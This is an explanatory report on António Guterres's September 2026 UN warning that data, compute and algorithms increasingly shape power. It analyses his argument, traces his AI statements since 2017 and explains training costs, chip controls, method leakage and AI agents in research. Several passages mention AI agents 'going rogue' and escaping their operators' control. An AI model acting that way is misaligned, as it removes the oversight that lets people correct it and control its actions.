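# Guterres's September 2026 warning that power now rests on data, computing capacity and algorithms

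## What Guterres said on 22 September 2026

In his last address to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that territory, industry and finance had historically shaped the balance of power, but that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine it. He added that this new power is highly concentrated and is advancing faster than people's ability to understand its consequences. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Guterres also urged leaders to end wars, address climate change and overhaul the UN's institutions.

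Modern AI is built from data, computing capacity and algorithms. Data means the text, images, recordings and other records from which an AI model learns. Computing capacity, or compute, means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Algorithms are the methods engineers use to design, train and run models, though Guterres seems to use the word for the finished systems too. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a reason for grouping the three. It says many leaders of the foremost AI companies believe that a model's performance rises at predictable rates as the model, its datasets and its compute grow.

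### The office and the occasion

A Secretary-General's formal power consists mostly of running the UN's staff and speaking for the organisation. He may also bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, offer to mediate in a conflict, and convene meetings and advisory groups. He cannot make law, punish a government that ignores him, or vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council. The Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, mostly passes recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision.

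Guterres admits that the UN can do little when the large states disagree. In Associated Press' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026), published a few days before the speech, he acknowledged that the UN's most powerful body is paralysed when it comes to ending conflicts. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) describes how he spent a decade trying to make the UN a mediator in wars and a forum for governing new technologies while major powers increasingly bypassed it. He had an audience for his warning about AI but could not compel anyone to act on it.

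That audience had come for the General Debate, the Assembly's yearly series of speeches by national leaders, who mostly do not answer one another. Presidents, prime ministers, monarchs and cabinet members each give their view of the world and of their own countries, as BreakingNews.ie's *UN chief warns of an age of reckless disruption* explained of the previous year's meeting. The Secretary-General speaks at the opening. About 130 heads of state and government were expected in New York in 2026, according to Cuarto Poder's *Guterres pide que la IA sea regulada con controles*. The speeches lasted six days. By the end, the word that stood out most was "peace", according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). This suggests that AI was not the leaders' main worry.

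Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, after ten years. *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (Lederer, 2026) called his address a "no-nonsense farewell speech". Parts of it were blunt for a UN secretary-general, as when he told the superpowers to recognise "that their power isn't so super".

### One story about power

Guterres began with what had gone wrong during his decade in office. ИноСМИ's *Путь к многополярности* (2026), a Russian translation that follows the speech in order, starts the list with brutal, drawn-out wars in which civilians were targets and hunger was a weapon. Inequality, lost trust and a climate crisis that had gone from abstract threat to daily fact come next, followed by AI, which had developed so fast that it caught even its creators off guard. Channel Africa's *Guterres warns humanity faces four defining tests of power* quotes him in English as saying,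 "Cracks have become canyons." He then told the Assembly that these crises were chapters of a single story about power: who has it, who lacks it, how its holders use it and how it is changing.

This framing shaped what he later said about AI. He grouped AI with war and debt as a question of who has power over whom, rather than presenting it as an engineering problem or an industry in need of rules.

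Power, on his account, is shifting in three ways:

- **Between states.** "New centres of economic, political and technological influence have emerged," he said, as Louis (2026), in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*, quotes him.
- **From governments to a few companies and individuals.** He called this an "extraordinary transfer of power" and said that the reach of those who gain by it now extends across politics, economies, flows of information, technology and civic life.
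- **From people to machines.** "Humans are increasingly handing over power to machines," he said. His examples were AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) "going rogue", and lethal autonomous weapons, which had passed from science fiction into military reality.

Meanwhile, he went on, the world's institutions still reflect the balance of power and the interests of an earlier era.

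Guterres said the move towards a multipolar world, one with several centres of power, is irreversible but could take either of two forms. The first is a world of deals and suspicion, with "fractured markets and weakened institutions", and he thought the world was in many respects heading there. The second, which he called "networked multipolarity", has many centres of influence bound together by trade, technology and politics under a common framework of international law. He hoped it would help the world avoid what he has called "the great fracture", a division into two rival blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. He acknowledged that competition would remain and said it could be healthy.

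Guterres describes influence spreading to more states, but he also describes AI as a power that few hold, and he does not resolve this tension in the reported speech. Both can be true, since a middle-sized country can gain weight in trade and diplomacy while the most advanced AI becomes concentrated in a few places. But if AI is also coming to determine the balance of power, the concentrated kind of power is growing in importance, and the move to multipolarity looks much less irreversible than he made out.

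### The four tests

Guterres said the future depends on how the world handles four tests of power: power over war and peace, power that piles up wealth and deepens inequality, power that feeds climate chaos, and the power that AI releases. He used these tests as headings for the rest of the speech.

On war and peace, he spoke about the Middle East, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar. Channel Africa reports that he again called for compliance with the International Court of Justice's orders on Gaza, and warned that the expansion of Israeli settlements in the West Bank threatens the two-state solution. He also urged reform of the Security Council, and called the absence of permanent African seats "unjust and indefensible".

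Speaking about inequality, Guterres contrasted record global wealth with widespread shortages of food, clean water, schooling and health care. He blamed an international financial system that burdens developing countries with debt and limits their money for development, and he called for faster debt relief and stronger development banks. He described climate change as the "most profound intergenerational power imbalance". He thought warming would almost certainly pass 1.5°C, and he wanted developed countries to triple their funding for climate adaptation.

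Three of the four tests concern forms of power that any of Guterres's predecessors would have recognised: armies, money and the industrial economy that burns the fuel. The fourth, AI, is new, and he treated it as another case of the same problem. He ended with a conclusion that applied to all four, that "the greatest power is not the power to dominate" but the power to build a future that works for everyone.

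### The passage on AI

Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, gives the fullest English account of this part, written for the South African technology site ITWeb. After the sentence on old and new sources of power, Guterres said: "This new power is highly-concentrated." It was developing remarkably fast, he said, and was "racing ahead" of people's capacity to grasp everything that would follow from it. He recalled having warned almost a decade earlier that AI could transform lives and also disrupt labour markets, security and societies. (He had: a timeline in the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* puts that warning to the Assembly in 2017.)

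Guterres then said, in the lines most of the coverage quoted, that "the danger is not technology" but "technology without accountability: Capability without oversight. Decision-making without transparency."

Guterres argued that governments with the greatest AI capabilities should take more of the responsibility. He compared their position with that of the Cold War nuclear powers, which were rivals but still built ways to reduce misunderstandings and manage escalation, and said AI calls for "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". His proposals included pacing the technology's development and a multilateral framework for managing its risks.

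He also pointed to three existing UN initiatives, none of which can give orders to companies or governments. The Global Digital Compact is an agreement among member states that sets out principles for governing AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess evidence but do not make rules. Shortly before the debate, it released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

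Guterres set two absolute limits. He said that children "must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems" and that machines must never make life-and-death decisions.

### Do the new sources replace the old ones?

Moyo quotes Guterres directly on concentration and speed, but the preceding sentence, on territory, industry and finance, appears only in Moyo's paraphrase. There, the balance of power is "increasingly being determined by data, computing capacity and algorithms". The UN's website carries the official text of the previous year's speech, Guterres (2025), *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, but searches turned up no official English text for 2026. It is therefore unconfirmed whether Guterres said "increasingly", or whether his verb was "determined", "shaped", "defined" or something else, and the strength of his claim depends on that wording.

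Wording changes easily in reports of this kind. Louis quotes Guterres on AI agents "going rogue", but the Russian translation says they are behaving ever more unpredictably, which is milder. It also calls the "extraordinary" transfer of power to companies unprecedented, which is stronger. A journalist's paraphrase could have made his words milder or stronger to the same degree.

Still, the reported wording and the rest of the speech both suggest Guterres meant that data, computing capacity and algorithms are becoming more important each year alongside territory, industry and finance, rather than replacing them. The word "increasingly" fits this reading. So does his advice to the superpowers that military power alone cannot secure peace, economic power alone cannot bring stability and technological power alone cannot guarantee security. That advice makes little sense unless all three still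 matter. He would also hardly have devoted one of his four tests to debt and development banks if he believed AI had made finance obsolete.

Even the weaker reading is a strong claim. If "determined" is faithful to what he said, Guterres said that AI is becoming the deciding factor in a state's strength, not just one factor among several. The claim to test is therefore that the new sources of power are gaining on the old and may come to outweigh them. He gave no date for this and no measure of how far it has gone.

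### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, with one step that he left unstated, the passage runs as follows:

1. Territory, industry and finance have historically shaped the balance of power.
2. Data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine it.
3. Few hands hold this new power.
4. It is advancing faster than people's ability to understand its full consequences.
5. (Unstated.) Those who build and hold it do not answer to adequate oversight, and they do not have to show how they reach their decisions.
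6. So the danger is "technology without accountability", and not technology as such.

Steps 1 and 2 concern AI's importance, not its danger. Without them, steps 3 and 4 would describe a concentrated, fast-moving and poorly understood industry, which would worry regulators but would not amount to a change in the world order.

Steps 3 and 4 support the conclusion separately, so someone who rejects one can still accept the conclusion because of the other. If a few people held all of a power, it would need checking even if everyone understood it. It would also need watching if thousands of people held it but nobody knew what it would do.

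Step 3 is vague as reported, because it doesn't identify the holders. An official United Nations text of a speech from earlier in 2026 is more specific, stating that a handful of companies and a handful of countries have the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. The September speech lists "algorithms" instead of "talent". Accountability would have to mean something different for companies than for countries, because a government can inspect and fine a company on its own soil, but no one has that kind of authority over a powerful government.

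Read literally, step 4 is almost trivially true, because nobody understands the *full* consequences of any important technology, such as the car, while it is spreading. The phrase "racing ahead" adds a more substantial claim. It implies that the gap between what AI can do and what people understand of it is widening, which could turn out to be false.

The argument depends heavily on step 5, which Guterres did not spell out. He came closest earlier in the speech, when he said that global institutions belong to a past era and that the mechanisms for collective action are "under growing strain". Those remarks support a claim about international oversight, but they do not show that national law, courts and regulators fail to hold AI companies to account. A reader who thinks that they do a tolerable job will reject step 5.

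The shift of power from people to machines raises a separate difficulty for the last step. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control is dangerous even in a country where the law holds those operators fully responsible. Accountability determines who pays for the damage. It may also make companies more careful beforehand, but care helps only to the extent that they know how to keep such a system under control. Guterres's "capability without oversight" could be stretched to cover this case, since oversight might mean engineers watching a machine as well as officials watching a company. But then some of the danger does lie in the technology, and better institutions would remove only part of it.

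## How the warning developed from 2017 to 2026

Guterres had already made most of the points about AI in his September 2026 speech to the Assembly, but separately and to different audiences. Over nine years his focus moved from what AI might do to jobs and security, to who owns it, and then to how that ownership affects the power of governments. The shift was not steady, though, and in the week before the speech he talked mostly about the danger of humans losing control of AI.

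### 2017 to 2025: from side effects to ownership

In a July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres quoted what he had told the General Debate in 2017. He had said AI was "a game changer" for development but might also have "a dramatic impact on labour markets", on global security and on "the very fabric of societies". By his count, only two other leaders mentioned AI that year. The passage did not mention who would build or own AI. The natural response to it would have been to retrain workers and hold talks among defence ministries.

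By 2024, Guterres was warning about the companies that controlled AI. *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024), a summary by the digital policy website Digital Watch, reports that he told that year's General Debate that a few companies held significant power over AI's development without adequate oversight. He also called AI an existential threat alongside the climate crisis, and warned that without global management it could cause the "Great Fracture" that he was still warning of in 2026. Brazil's speaker warned of knowledge oligopolies that same day, and Colombia's warned of a global oligarchy. Guterres's complaint about concentration was therefore already common among governments that had little AI of their own.

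In September 2025 Guterres put five choices to the Assembly, on peace, human rights, climate, AI and UN reform, in that order. He said AI's advance was "outpacing regulation and responsibility" and "concentrated in a few hands", though he didn't say whose. He also said no company should be above the law.

The 2025 address mainly added a concern for countries without AI. Guterres said that every country must be able to design and develop AI, not just consume it, and that none should be locked into systems "it cannot shape or trust". He therefore proposed voluntary financing for computing power, data and skills in developing nations. He presented these as things poor countries needed, and would later use nearly the same list to describe power.

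Elsewhere in the same address, Guterres welcomed an increasingly multipolar world and closed by saying that power does not lie with "those who dominate or divide", much as he would close a year later, but he didn't connect these remarks to AI. He didn't link power to AI at a Security Council debate that month either, where he said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General warns humanity cannot rely on algorithms*. That was an early form of his later point about people handing power to machines, but he was talking about peace and security, and his first request was for strict human oversight of military AI.

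### January 2026: the transfer of power

Guterres (2026) made the connection through wealth in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*, a speech of 15 January 2026 on his priorities for the year. He said that the top one percent held 43 percent of the world's financial assets, and that the richest 500 people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in a year. He also said that the very richest and "the companies they control" were in charge as never before. When a handful of individuals can sway elections or dictate the terms of public debate, he said, the problem is no longer just inequality but also the corruption of institutions.

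Guterres's example was AI, which he called, together with "the algorithms shaping our lives", "too consequential to be controlled only by a few companies". By algorithms he seems to have meant mostly the software that chooses what people see online, since he complained that it was tuned to make money from attention and outrage, and asked how to protect children from its "tyranny". Such software is much narrower than the most capable AI models. When he spoke of algorithms again in September, alongside data and computing capacity, he may have meant both. But swaying another country's voters is a different kind of power from having better technology than its army, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

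Two weeks later, in *Secretary-General's press conference on his 2026 priorities*, Guterres (2026) said the world was witnessing "perhaps the greatest transfer of power of our times". He said power was moving from governments to private technology companies, not to people.

One reporter pointed out that the companies' values now rival the GDP of some countries, and asked whether governments should look at their size. Guterres answered that many countries have monopoly laws, which they should adapt to the realities of new technologies. Asked a follow-up question about American technology companies, he explained why he thought power was moving. He said that "power today relates essentially to data", and that companies were gaining both the data and "the capacity to manage data".

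This answer is the closest forerunner of the September sentence. It makes a stronger claim, because "essentially" leaves less room for other sources of power than the later "increasingly" does. It is also narrower, because he named one resource instead of three and compared companies with governments, not states with each other. The September list can be read as an expansion of this answer, with computing capacity and algorithms as the means of managing data. The argument is weak, though. Governments also hold enormous amounts of data, so the argument depends mostly on his claim that they are losing the ability to use it, and he offered no evidence for that.

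Another reporter asked whether the UN had any leverage over companies as powerful as states. "We do not have leverage," Guterres said, and added that the UN has no power to regulate AI globally. He hoped that the Scientific Panel and a yearly dialogue among governments would lead to agreement on some guardrails.

At this press conference, Guterres mentioned all three shifts in power that he would describe in September. He spoke of emerging economies gaining influence and of a "networked" multipolarity, of governments losing power to companies, and of the need to prevent any "loss of control by humans". But he raised them at separate points in his remarks and answers, and had not yet connected them in a single account.

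### February to July: countries as holders

In his earlier warnings, Guterres had named only companies and rich people as the few who held this power. In February 2026, he added countries in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi. He said that the future of AI should not be decided by "a handful of countries" or left to "the whims of a ...". He also said that no child should be a test subject for unregulated AI, a line he repeated almost word for word in September.

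On 1 July, Guterres introduced the Scientific Panel's first report to the press. He drew a single lesson from it, that the further AI advances without shared rules, "the less say governments and people will have" in how it turns out (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He treated speed here as a cause of the loss of power, whereas in September he presented speed and concentration side by side.

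Five days later, in Geneva, Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance with three warnings, which he attributed to the Panel's science.

The first was about speed. The internet took fifteen years to reach a billion people, he said, and AI took two. AI systems now write code, act online and make choices with less and less human oversight, while the institutions meant to govern them were designed for machines that follow commands. The figures show how quickly people took up AI but not how well anyone understands it, and in September he would complain about that lack of understanding.

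The second warning, about power, was that computing power, data and talent were concentrated in a few companies and countries, and that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He thought delay would make this worse: "The longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets." This warning is his most precise statement on the subject because he identified both the resources and who held them.

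The third was about truth. He said that a lie made with a machine's help can now persuade as well as the truth can, and that people can dismiss authentic evidence as fake. A society that can't agree on what is real "cannot defend itself". The reported September speech included little of this beyond a mention of information flows among the things that companies now reach into.

Guterres also made the best case against his worry in the Geneva speech. He said that throughout history too few people in too few places had held expertise, and that AI could become "the great equalizer of the twenty-first century". He imagined a mother in a rural clinic whose scan is read in minutes, and a smallholder who plants with the same forecasts as the biggest agribusiness. Both could use AI without owning it. AI might therefore spread the power that comes from expertise while concentrating power over the systems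 that supply it, and Guterres never said which effect he expected to be larger.

Guterres was more tactful in China. In his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, published in the UN press release *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026), he said that computing power, data resources and technical expertise "remain concentrated", but did not say where. He repeated that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. He asked whether AI would "concentrate power or expand opportunity", but did not mention the transfer of power from governments to companies. He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". The praise fits his argument, since models that other countries can adapt are one way around the concentration he described, though he may also have been flattering his hosts.

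### August and September 2026: control, then power again

In August Guterres gave the Financial Times an interview about power in which AI did not come up. The Irish Times, which reprinted it, quotes him as saying that superpowers should "understand the limits of their power". He cited Russia's failure to subdue Ukraine and America's failure to subdue Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz. He described middle powers, the countries just below the superpowers, as a rising force and considered this a very positive trend. He warned, as he had in January, that Europe before the First World War was multipolar too. These remarks contain almost all of the first shift he would describe in September, but they base it on armies and geography. Iran's success in holding off a superpower by closing a strait fits awkwardly with his September claim that data and algorithms increasingly determine the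 balance of power.

Guterres returned to AI on 16 September, when he met the press before the leaders arrived. He gave nearly half his remarks to it, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), but he focused on safety. He listed "runaway artificial intelligence" first among three existential threats, ahead of the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against a race to the bottom. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he objected to companies or countries pausing on their own. He said voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, and that if AI development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions".

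Neither report includes any comment from him on who owns AI. The next day he told the Associated Press that countries developing AI at "a higher capacity" should exchange information, set up mechanisms for transparency and, ideally, help create a multilateral mechanism for avoiding the risks. He was asking states to address a shared danger, and a government could agree to all of it without objecting to the concentration of AI in a few companies.

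At his press conference on 16 September, according to Xinhua, Guterres said that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that development was racing ahead of our understanding of the risks. On 22 September he made the claim himself, and widened it from the risks to the "full consequences".

### What was new on 22 September

The table shows what he described as concentrated on each occasion, who held it and what he wanted done.

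| Date | What is concentrated | Who holds it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | Power over AI's development | A few companies | Global Digital Compact, cooperation through the UN |
| 23 September 2025 | AI's advancement | "A few hands" | Common standards, the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, financing for poorer countries |
| 15 January 2026 | Wealth, and control of AI and algorithms | The ultra-rich and their companies | Guardrails, accountability, shared standards |
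| 29 January 2026 | Data and the capacity to manage it | Private technology companies | Updated monopoly laws, the Panel and Dialogue, a fund for poorer countries |
| 18 February 2026 | Decisions about AI's future | A few countries and billionaires | Human oversight, a fund for skills, data and computing power |
| 6 July 2026 | Computing power, data and talent | A few companies and countries | Common safety tests, red lines, capacity-building, transparency |
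| 17 July 2026 | Computing power, data resources and technical expertise | Not named | Open models, affordable computing power, training, common safety standards |
| 22 September 2026 | Data, computing capacity and algorithms | Not named in the AI passage; elsewhere, a few corporations and individuals | Responsible pacing, a risk-management framework, independent oversight |

The historical comparison was new. Guterres had not compared data and computing power with territory, industry and finance in any of the earlier speeches in the table. In January he had said what power relates to "today" but not what it used to relate to. The comparison turns a complaint about companies and a plea for poorer countries into a claim about the world order, and it is the part of the warning with the least basis in his earlier speeches.

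"Algorithms" had also replaced talent, expertise and skills. The change may have been a speechwriter's choice, or even Moyo's. If it was deliberate, it somewhat shifts the emphasis from people to what they have made. Talented people can emigrate, change employers or train others, and a government can try to develop more talent, whereas a company can keep an algorithm secret or give it away.

Guterres said "private technology companies" held this power in January and "a handful of private corporations and individuals" in September, in the words that Louis quotes, though he had been talking about rich individuals since 15 January. He also made the claim a little more modest, calling the transfer of power "extraordinary" rather than "perhaps the greatest" of our times. In that sentence he left out the handful of countries he had named in New Delhi and Geneva. When he turned to the leading AI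 governments later in the speech, he did not accuse them of holding too much power.

Guterres had long called for human oversight of machines. In September 2026 he also described the loss of that oversight as a transfer of power, in the same terms as the transfer from governments to companies. This parallel made the speech simpler, but a company that gains power has goals and can bargain, and it is far from obvious that the same is true of an AI agent that has gone wrong.

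His remedies changed too. In 2025 he had said that the question was "not how to stop it, but how to steer it". A year later he wanted what Moyo reports as the "responsible pacing" of AI development, with the Cold War rivals as his model. He had also dropped the idea of updating monopoly laws, his one proposal that directly addressed the companies' size. He suggested it in answer to a reporter in January, but it does not appear in the New Delhi, Geneva or Shanghai speeches, or in the reports of the September address.

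## How data, computing capacity and algorithms each confer power

A resource gives its holder power over other people only if they need it and the holder can withhold it. People need data, computing capacity and algorithms because each makes AI models more capable. The three differ much more in how easily they can be withheld. A company can keep others from using its chips, but it will struggle to keep a method secret for long.

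### What goes into a training run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers set these numbers by training the model on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. The data supply the tokens, the algorithms determine the model's design and how the program adjusts the parameters, and the chips do the arithmetic.

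A common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make the prediction and about four to calculate the adjustment.

By the rule, training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵, operations. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40 percent of that because they spend time waiting for data. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in three million seconds, or about 35 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $33 million.

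The example's $33 million covers only the final run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to press reports cited in *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development. A developer who could afford the final run but not the earlier experiments probably wouldn't know what to train.

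Companies pay for all this because larger training runs have reliably produced better models, the pattern that Segal described. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains that these "scaling laws" predict how well a model will guess the next token, but less reliably predict when it will be able to do a particular job. Still, developers trusted them enough to double the compute behind notable models about every six months from 2010 to 2023, mostly by buying more chips.

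The inputs also depend on one another. Under the rule of thumb, a developer who obtains twice as much text needs twice as many chip-hours to train the same model on all of it, so a large store of data is much less useful to a developer without the chips to train on it.

### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is the easiest of the three to withhold. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and whoever physically possesses it can disconnect everyone else, as a cloud company can do to customers who rent its chips. Sastry and colleagues add that governments can count chips, look up what each can do and usually find the data centres that house them, but they cannot tell from outside what the chips are calculating.

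Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design them, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the most advanced ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three firms make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Controlling a step in chip production gives a different kind of power from owning a data centre. An AI company with a million chips can outdo its rivals, but TSMC, or a government with authority over TSMC, could keep it from getting more. Guterres's term "computing capacity" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of power.

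Governments already use this power, though imperfectly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. The controls have clearly made chips harder to get, but they only partly exclude China.

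Chips also become outdated quickly. Among leading designs of recent years, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Unlike territory, which a country can hold for centuries, a lead in computing capacity is lost within a few years if a developer stops buying chips. This favours whoever can keep paying for new chips and getting them delivered.

A holder of chips can switch them from one purpose to another quickly, and more easily than most other industrial machines. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons, and in one week the chips allotted to a type of training for models of that class fell by 59 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

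### Data

Training data include public web pages, books, computer code, the records that a company's own users create and, increasingly, text generated by other AI models. Quality matters as well as quantity. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later. His best guess for the pace of progress implies that training became about a million times more efficient over that period, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for the whole gain. He suspects that better data explain much of the rest. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate examples for the tasks they care about and build practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs.

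If Ho is right, much of what people call progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which blurs two of Guterres's three categories.

Some data is easier to withhold than other data. Anyone can copy a public web page, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. But a company that stores emails, medical records or chatbot conversations can refuse to share them. A popular product therefore gives its owner examples that rivals can't download, such as which answers people accepted and where they gave up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this data improves a model, because companies don't publish comparisons of models trained with and without it.

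Data can also give power without any advanced model. A company that knows where people go and what they buy can aim advertising at them, and a government can use the same records to watch them. Guterres may have meant something like this in January, when he said that power "relates essentially to data". This is power over the people the data describe, and having it doesn't necessarily mean the holder can build better AI than a rival.

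### Algorithms

A better algorithm lets a developer get more from the same chips. Suppose an engineer finds a training method twice as efficient as the one in the example. The developer can then save money or build a better model:

| | Old method | New method, same capability | New method, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 35 days | 17 days | 35 days |
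| Cost | $33 million | $17 million | $33 million |
| Operations the old method would need for an equal model | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

Researchers call the quantity in the bottom row "effective compute". A rival with half as many chips would match the larger developer if it alone had the new method. Once both have the method, the ratio of their effective compute returns to two to one, but the gap in operations is twice as large as it was before either had it.

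Nobody knows exactly how fast methods improve. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), was that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain a year. Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold, and counts better data as part of the gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research non-profit MIRI, estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain a year for matching a capability that some model has already reached. The estimates vary partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and partly because a model can do well on a test without being equally good at real work.

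Even at the slow estimate, a threefold gain each year, the $33 million run would cost about $11 million after one year and just over $1 million after three, without any fall in the price of chips. At tenfold, it would cost about $33,000 after three years. Nobody can count on keeping an old capability scarce at that pace, so the advantage lies in having the newest one.

Some methods also help the owners of large computers most. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs are tiny compared with a frontier model's, so they are weak evidence that the advantage keeps growing at that scale. If it does, a published method can widen the lead of those with the largest computers,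 even though everyone is free to use it.

### How methods leak

Methods are hard to keep secret. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho describes several ways they spread:

- **Papers and other public information.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to start rivals working on it.
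- **Staff moves.** Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and others gossip.
- **Training on another model's outputs.** A developer can put many questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models.

Ho thinks such borrowing probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. The richer company can copy too. A developer who learns a secret on the day a model comes out still needs perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. He finds distillation the most promising route, since it may cut the compute needed several times over, but a leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself or to chosen customers. Ho calls his evidence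 limited, and much of it comes from a few tests that distilled models may do unusually well on.

Even so, the leaders seem to keep a capability to themselves only briefly. *Are open models catching up*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests. That lag reflects more than how fast methods leak, since the developers of open models also invent their own.

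Guterres also seems to use "algorithm" to mean the finished system, whose parameters are stored in a file. Once someone publishes or steals that file, anyone with enough chips can run the system. Until then, its owner can keep the file on private servers, sell access and cut off any customer, so the system is much easier to withhold than the ideas that went into it.

### AI workers

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 400 billion operations per token for the invented model. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so suppose the 20,000 chips run at only 4 percent of their top speed. They would produce two million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The computer that took 35 days to train one model could then run 40,000 copies of it continuously, and a computer twice the size could run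 80,000.

Running models now matters as much as training them. A company or government that wanted ten times as many programmers used to have to hire and pay them. For work that agents do well, it can now use more chips instead, so two users of the same model may be able to get very different amounts of work from it, depending on how many chips they have.

AI companies are already using agents this way in their own research. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that this spending was recently doubling about every month.

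AI agents can do some parts of research cheaply but are still poor at others, so an hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives later results from OpenAI. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs models.

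Extra workers also don't guarantee extra discoveries. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results. Trammell thinks this could limit progress even if AI did all the research. Better coordination would loosen the limit. Trammell's example is Anthropic's teams of agents, which let a single project make good use of more compute at once.

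If agents speed up research, compute will help its holders get better algorithms, which will let them do more with the same chips. Ho says the gains so far are "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expects that to change within a few years. OpenAI says compute already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

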